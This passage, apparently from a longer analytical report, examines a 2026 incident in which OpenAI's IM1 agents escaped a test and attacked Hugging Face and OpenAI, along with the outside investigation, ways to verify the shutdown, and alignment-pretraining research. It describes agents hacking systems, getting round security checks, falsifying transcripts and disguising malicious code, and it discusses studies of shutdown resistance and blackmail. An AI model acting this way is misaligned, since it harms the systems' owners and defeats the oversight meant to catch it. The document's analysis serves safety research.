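Moës's demand for an industry-wide approach already had support inside the leading companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

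The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow automated AI development deliberately if it began to outrun society's ability to understand or control it. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) quotes the letter's aim, to "buy time to address emerging risks", and describes industry leaders as joining calls for a pause. That description is too strong, because the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to stop immediately.

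In Washington that week, Altman said he agreed with many of the letter's principles and that OpenAI's own researchers had helped draft it. Nolan does not list him among the signatories or report which principles he had reservations about. His support could reflect a sincere belief in slowing down, but it also suited OpenAI commercially, because requiring rivals to pause helps a company that has already done so.

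The letter answers the competitive objection better than OpenAI's pause could. If every leading developer slowed under the same rules and could check that the others had too, none would fall behind by being careful. No such system existed in July, so OpenAI's decision cannot show how the company would behave under one.

### The records that would reveal OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI should already have much of the evidence needed to choose between these explanations. Its framework promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request summaries. A late-July recommendation that treated IM1 or the models in training as possibly Critical would show that the company believed its rules required the first pause. If the July records cover only the compromised servers and how long they would take to rebuild, the company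 paused mostly to make repairs.

The conditions for restarting the largest run would be equally useful evidence. If in early August OpenAI wrote down the test results it needed, and it restarted the run only after the models achieved them, the hold was a real safety check. If it wrote the conditions in the last days of August, or changed them as Astra's release approached, the critics who feared commercial pressure would have a much stronger case. The financial theory would need different evidence, such as a message to investors or the board that proposed the pause as an explanation for poor results.

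## What outsiders could check once the model was locked away

OpenAI locked IM1 away in late July, which reduced the chance that it would attack anyone again but also prevented researchers from experimenting on the model that had done most of the damage. The company had already stopped all use of IM1 when three outside investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, so they had to work from records of what its agents had done.

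### Sealing the model or studying it

IM1's agents escaped during a test, so more tests could have led to another escape. OpenAI wrote in its 18 August post that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The danger was higher than usual in late July because OpenAI was still rebuilding research systems that its agents had taken over. Each person with access to the weights also adds an account that a thief could steal. OpenAI had never planned to sell IM1, so no customer lost anything when it was deactivated.

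Saved records also made the model itself less necessary, and OpenAI based its August explanation of IM1's behaviour on them.

A saved record shows only what an agent did once, in one set of circumstances. With access to the model, researchers can change one circumstance and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems before another agent posted "GO". Researchers could cut the record off just before that message and have IM1 continue from there 200 times with the message and 200 times without it. If it went ahead 150 times with the message and 40 times without, the message would have raised the rate from 20 to 75 per cent. The record contains only one continuation, so it cannot show whether the agent would have gone ahead without the message.

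Researchers with the weights could also inspect the model's internal activity while it made such a choice and test OpenAI's new detectors on it.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to. A language model produces only text, and separate software carries out the commands it writes. Investigators could run IM1 on a computer with no network connection, give it a saved record and read the next command it wrote without executing it. That would be enough for the "GO" experiment, though not for studying how hundreds of agents behave together over several days. Someone would still have to decrypt the weights and guard the machine. That was a lot to ask of OpenAI's security staff in the last week of July, but it was more reasonable by mid-August, when OpenAI had resumed some training under new controls.

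Commercial secrecy may have been another reason. OpenAI removed some details of IM1's training and use from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property, and outsiders might have learned some of those details by questioning the model. But secrecy would not explain why OpenAI shut out its own researchers, so it is unlikely to have been the only reason.

### The evidence METR and Redwood Research had

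The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. OpenAI originally agreed to give them two days on its premises. It then invited them back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, for six days in all.

The extra visits gave the investigators much better evidence. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how agents generally behaved. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main message board. Some were duplicates, leaving about 1,300 in total. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.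 They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts had small gaps.

Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of some of its systems, so METR could not rule out that the agents had altered the board before it was copied, though it thought this unlikely.

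Three people could not have read all this material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 3 million tokens has about 2.25 million words, at a typical three-quarters of a word per token, and would take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One person working full time would need nearly a century to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. It found that these agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the reviewing agent did not make clear that another agent's deception was malicious. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

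Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treated the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people can use AI to counter rogue AI, and thought the idea "came up short". That is too harsh, because without AI the investigators would have learned far less in six days. But it would have been safer to have a different developer's model do the reading, or at least check part of it.

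### The terms of the investigation

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. METR used the credits for the analysis, so they were not a reward for reaching a particular conclusion.

OpenAI's control over publication is a more serious concern. METR could broadly describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. OpenAI also suggested other changes, and METR revised some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response.

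METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions with future access in mind, because a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR stands by its findings, and OpenAI's right to redact did not stop it from publishing a different explanation of the agents' motives from OpenAI's. But readers cannot tell what the report would have emphasised without these pressures.

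### Questions the investigation could not answer

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate an AI model's behaviour after an incident. Its agreement with OpenAI the next day omitted three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced their behaviour. Finding out what the agents might have done in other circumstances would have been very difficult without running IM1. The other two depended more on OpenAI's records, and the company investigated them itself.

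The agreement set seven questions. OpenAI requested one of them, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair and its answer useful, but the agreement let investigators examine faults in the test and not in the training.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI restricted the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Most of the July attack on OpenAI's own systems fell outside the period, and the agreement excluded the rest. METR also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its repairs.

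According to Fortune (2026), much of the commentary on the reports was about why the investigators had only six days and why OpenAI had kept them away from the attack on its own network. Evidence of that attack was also the most likely to disappear, because OpenAI erased the compromised machines it knew about and reinstalled their software. This is a normal way to remove an intruder, but it can destroy traces of what the intruder did. OpenAI does not mention copying the disks first in its account of this step, though it did preserve the storage of the package server it had taken offline on 5 July.

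Even for the days that METR studied, the transcripts cannot show how often an IM1 agent would look for a way out. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The 1,200 on the message board would be 4 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, but only 2 per cent if it launched 60,000. Nearly all of METR's transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so METR had few transcripts from other agents for comparison.

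### Why the investigation did not verify the shutdown

METR reports that its investigators could not query IM1, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR's only support for the second statement is a footnote quoting the sentence about deactivation from OpenAI's 28 July update. Its report is therefore not independent evidence that IM1 was off.

The investigators' lack of access is weak evidence that the model was shut down, because a company can keep visitors away from a model that its staff are still using. To confirm the shutdown, they would have had to examine OpenAI's storage, permissions and running jobs, which the agreement did not allow for. OpenAI shut down the checkpoint it had overlooked on the day the investigators arrived, and they had no mandate to look for others.

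The security company CrowdStrike was better placed to check the deactivation. OpenAI says it hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but doesn't say whether those included the deactivation. It also says CrowdStrike was assisting its lawyers. US law often lets a company keep such work confidential, so even if CrowdStrike did check the deactivation, the public may never learn the result.

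### What members of Congress asked

Members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI two letters soon after it announced the deactivation. The first, dated 31 July, came from Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked for a briefing on how the models had escaped and why OpenAI had apparently failed to notice. They cited the update in which OpenAI had announced the deactivation three days earlier, but did not ask what had happened to the model or whether OpenAI was preserving evidence.

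The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) released the other letter on 10 August. It had 29 signatories, including Ramirez, and 23 numbered questions. The signatories asked OpenAI to publish its incident logs and to provide the agents' instructions and reasoning, or at least a detailed description of the reasoning. Forlini later noted that the exact instructions were also missing from OpenAI's technical report.

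Two of the questions touched on what had happened to IM1. In one, the members asked whether OpenAI was using the same versions of the models internally for other purposes. In the other, they cited Altman's podcast remark about pausing training, which the letter dates to 28 July, and asked whether the pause covered all models or "just the prototype that you state has been deactivated". The words "that you state" attribute the claim to OpenAI without endorsing it. But the members did not ask for proof of the deactivation, the names of those who could reverse it or a commitment to preserve the weights.

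The July attack logs they requested would not have settled the matter either, because those logs record what the agents did before the shutdown. Checking the shutdown requires records from 25 July onwards. Publishing the attack logs in full would have been risky, since they contain stolen credentials and working attack methods, but OpenAI could have shown them to Congress in confidence. Its reply, which Casar called insufficient, came a week after the deadline.

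By then, lawmakers were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Any law that let the government order a model shut down would raise the same problem of checking that the company had complied.

### How OpenAI could prove that IM1 is off

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims that AI developers make. "Permanently deactivated" is too vague to test this way. OpenAI could instead make narrower claims: that it has accounted for every known checkpoint, that nobody has run one since a given date, and that no employee can run one alone.

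To account for the checkpoints, an auditor would start with the training system's log, which normally records each time a run saves one, and compare it with what is in storage. The figures below are invented.

| IM1 checkpoints | Number |
|---|---|
| Saved during training, according to the log | 400 |
| Now in restricted storage | 352 |
| Deleted, with a record of the deletion | 45 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 |

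The auditor would then search for the missing three. One way is to compare hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files' contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the search would find exact copies even if someone had renamed them. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the search would miss a compressed copy or a model that OpenAI had made by training IM1 further. To find those, the auditor would need records of which model each later training run started from.

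Access logs would help an auditor check whether anyone had run IM1. Companies often keep encryption keys in a separate service that records every request to use them. After the rekeying, the log for IM1's key should be almost empty, and OpenAI should be able to explain each entry. Administrators can sometimes edit logs, so an auditor would have more trust in copies sent to a system that OpenAI's staff could not change.

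Measuring computing power would be a much weaker check. If a company had 500,000 chips and someone ran the model on eight of them, it would use 0.0016 per cent of the total, too little to stand out.

OpenAI and an outside custodian could each hold an essential part of the key, so that neither could restore or run IM1 alone. The custodian might be a government testing institute, an audit firm or a court-appointed expert. Together, they could agree to open the model for an approved experiment. This would largely reconcile the aims of sealing the model and keeping it available as evidence.

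The custodian would also need to know that the sealed files contained IM1. The parties could check this using METR's transcripts. Given the same preceding text, IM1 should usually assign higher probabilities than a different model would to the words its agents wrote. The parties would have to open the files once to do this, on an isolated machine, and could run experiments like the "GO" test in the same session.

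These checks could not prove that no copy exists, because someone could have copied the weights before the shutdown without leaving a record. But they would catch the more likely failures, such as a forgotten server, a researcher's private copy, or a later decision to bring the model back quietly.

### The evaluators OpenAI admitted in the autumn

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 12 September Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed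 that the pilot fell short, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

The new terms are still better than the summer's in some respects. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas METR and Redwood had three people for six days. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

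But neither evaluator's assignment includes checking that a retired model is still off. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

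OpenAI could add that task to a later phase of the pilot. California's lawsuit over the breach might also lead to a check that OpenAI has not volunteered for, because a judge can order a company to preserve evidence and let the other side's experts examine it.

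## What a permanent shutdown might teach later models

AI developers train new models largely on text from the internet, which now includes many accounts of what OpenAI did to IM1. Andrew Curran, an independent writer on AI quoted by Nolan, worried that later, more capable models might draw a lesson from these accounts: "if you break out, don't ever report it". He thought they might also learn not to surrender if caught, because "the penalty is death".

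Curran did not think IM1 had meant any harm, since it was only trying to pass its test. He was concerned that OpenAI's language about the model was becoming more final, and that the full incident report might add more damning details. For him to be right, later models would have to know about the shutdown and change their behavior because of it, to avoid the same fate.

### Whether later models will know about it

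Training text collected after July 2026 will almost certainly include descriptions of the incident. News outlets covered the breach heavily, and OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR all published long accounts of it. A model trained on older text could still find this coverage if it had web access.

But the published record does not fit Curran's lesson about reporting. No agent is known to have told a human about the attack, so OpenAI could not have punished one for doing so. METR had an AI system examine the few agents that considered reporting the attack. According to that analysis, they stayed silent mainly because reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI kept selling it.

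Curran's point about surrender is harder to dismiss. OpenAI shut IM1 down soon after discovering what its agents had done, and a model could learn from this that being discovered is dangerous.

### Whether text about AI changes how models behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added invented news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the training text. AI systems misbehaved in the text added for one version and behaved well in the text added for the other.

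The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The wrong action was always tempting, for example because it would help an AI avoid being shut down. Some scenarios matched the invented documents, and others came from a textbook that the researchers had not used to write those documents.

| Training text | Wrong choices, matching scenarios | Wrong choices, textbook scenarios |
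|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but examples of AI behaving badly had much less effect than examples of it behaving well. The documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of wrong choices by six percentage points in matching scenarios and had no effect in other scenarios.

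Coverage of one shutdown would also make up a far smaller share of a later model's training text. If that text included 100,000 accounts of the breach, each 1,000 tokens long, out of 15 trillion tokens in total, the accounts would make up about 0.0007 per cent of it. That is roughly 1,500 times smaller than the share that produced the six-point rise.

That comparison may understate the effect. Tice and colleagues tested models before post-training and found that documents added late in training had more influence, even with a tenth as much added text. The accounts of IM1 are also unusually relevant to OpenAI's next models. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that if AI develops gradually, new systems will base their expectations of themselves more on evidence about similar current systems than on older ideas about AI. That is a prediction, not an experimental result, but IM1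 is certainly a closer precedent for an OpenAI model than fictional AI is.

After all four versions went through the same post-training, the one that had learned from documents about misbehaving AI made fewer wrong choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

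These models were too small to work as agents, and their post-training did not include the kind of RL that OpenAI used on IM1. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used a model and training closer to IM1's. It trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on the documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AI. These copies, and a copy trained on neither set, then went through RL on subjects such as mathematics and coding.

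On the original scenarios, the three models differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the earlier study. In tests where the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Some of those tests used impossible coding problems, which makes them a fairly good parallel to ExploitGym.

The most relevant of OpenAI's tests threatened a model with replacement and gave it a chance to blackmail someone. Here the content of the documents did matter. The model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad ones, but even the latter did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any documents about AI safety may have helped, whatever the AI in them did. RL did not improve behaviour on this test, although it did on the other conversational tests.

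Anthropic found a stronger effect in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examined why an earlier Claude model had blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the model's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared it for such situations, so it fell back on expectations from pretraining. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The gap in safety training was as important to the explanation as the science fiction emphasised in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

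In another experiment at Anthropic, the benefit of such documents lasted through RL. That RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's RL rewarded correct answers, which may be why the documents had so little effect on its agents. OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to a model like IM1, though its researchers left out the safety training that a released model would have.

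Documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning and found that the models could adopt different values depending on which documents they had read beforehand. But this influence can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships to routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest ship gave the same answer. When the two later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

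The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

If real training works similarly, the behaviour that OpenAI rewards will matter much more than what it said about IM1. A modest number of examples that reward honest reporting could outweigh a lot of press coverage. Likewise, a few rewards for successful concealment could undo the effect of many inspiring stories, and asking the model about its values might not reveal the change.

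Concealment may be harder to train away than a preference for profit. *Alignment midtraining for animals* points out that a model only pretending to be aligned would behave in training exactly like an aligned one, so training would have nothing to correct. To reward honesty about a breach, a developer needs situations in which it knows about the breach and the model is unaware of this.

### Whether a model would act to avoid being shut down

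The July agents are poor evidence that models fear being shut down. METR's AI systems sorted the motives of 100 attackers into seven kinds, and avoiding shutdown was not one of them.

Many agents agreed to risk ending their own runs to gather information for the others. One got permission to disable its own target program if it accepted "permadeath", and decided to go ahead. Another volunteered to test a way of resetting its container, and its record stops right after that. A third had a large budget left but thought it had little chance of passing its task, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

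These agents were giving up single runs while hundreds of other copies of the same model carried on, so their choices do not show how a model would react to the withdrawal of every copy. Other research, including Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance*, has found that some models sometimes get around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown.

A model trying to finish a task has a reason to hide a breach if people would stop it when they found out, even if it doesn't fear permanent shutdown. In July, agents often worked around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found only rare, weak signs that they were hiding from humans. One agent labelled a malicious code change "isolated diagnostics". Another considered keeping a method off the message board, partly because wider use might lead to a "service patch".

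A later model could learn from the public record that human attention ends this kind of work. This danger is more plausible than the one Curran described, and gentler language from OpenAI would not have removed it.

### How other developers and models compare

Curran also said that OpenAI's language was harsher than anything said publicly about Microsoft's chatbots Tay and Bing. The available evidence supports him. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages soon after its launch in 2016. Microsoft called some of the replies "inappropriate" and said, "We’re making some adjustments" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). When Bing's chatbot had disturbing conversations with users in 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped its use.

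But neither chatbot had broken into another company, so stronger language about IM1 is unsurprising. IM1 also wasn't the first model to be described as gone for good. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model* reports that OpenAI announced in January 2026 it would retire GPT-4o "permanently", citing falling use. The words "kill" and "permanently" may have come from the press rather than OpenAI, but press reports also go into training text. A model that learned from both cases would know that companies withdraw popular, harmless models as well as dangerous ones, which weakens the link between being caught and being shut down.

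The public record also includes the case of the model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's description of strengthening that model and then restoring access under monitoring. This gives later models an example of an AI that people caught, corrected and put back to work.

Anthropic has gone further to make retirement less final. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when facing replacement.

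IM1 might not have qualified under such a policy, because only a few OpenAI staff used it. In practice, its treatment was fairly similar, since OpenAI encrypted the weights and has not reported destroying them. But OpenAI emphasised that IM1 was gone, whereas Anthropic promised to keep its models.

### Whether OpenAI should have acted differently

The strongest reply to Curran is that developers must be able to switch off a model that has caused harm. Palisade Research makes the same point about AI in general. A company that left a dangerous model running because it worried about how later models might interpret the shutdown would have given up some of its control. Leaving IM1 in use could also have taught later models that an attack on another company has no consequences.

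Curran's word "penalty" is also questionable. Unlike a low score in RL, deactivation doesn't change the model's weights, so it teaches IM1 nothing. It can work as a punishment only through what people write about it. OpenAI therefore had good reason to choose its words carefully, and "quarantining", the word it used in August, sounds less like an execution than "permanently deactivated" does.

The experiments suggest that adding good examples would help more than softening bad ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". Accounts of AI systems considering a harmful action and rejecting it, such as this refusal, are close to what worked best for Tice and colleagues.

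OpenAI could also publish cases in which a model reported a problem and the company fixed it without withdrawing the model. It could not honestly promise this outcome every time, because a model that admits to a breach may still be too dangerous to run.

### What would support or weaken the worry

Researchers could test Curran's argument by taking a base model whose training text predates July 2026 and training three copies of it further. One copy would train on the real coverage of the breach, another on the same coverage with mentions of the shutdown removed, and the third on a version in which an agent reports the breach and OpenAI repairs and restores the model. All three would then need identical post-training, including RL.

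The researchers could put each copy in a sealed test where it was likely to break a rule, and give it an easy way to tell a human if it did. In some trials, they would tell the copy that the company withdraws any model found breaking the rules, and in others that being caught would only end the task.

If the copy trained on the real coverage hid more breaches than the copy that had not read about the shutdown, especially when it faced withdrawal, that would strongly support Curran. If the two hid breaches equally often, the shutdown story would not explain the behavior. If every copy hid breaches even when discovery would only end the task, the likelier cause would be training that rewards finishing the task by any means. The researchers would need about 1,100 trials of each copy in each condition to detect a difference as small as the six points that Tice and colleagues found, assuming a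 similar starting rate.

Once OpenAI has models trained on text from after the breach, its monitors could also search the models' written reasoning for mentions of IM1 while deciding whether to report something. If a model gave IM1's deactivation as its reason for hiding a breach, that would be strong evidence for Curran's view. Finding no such mentions would be weaker evidence against it, because GPT-6 Astra was already less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.
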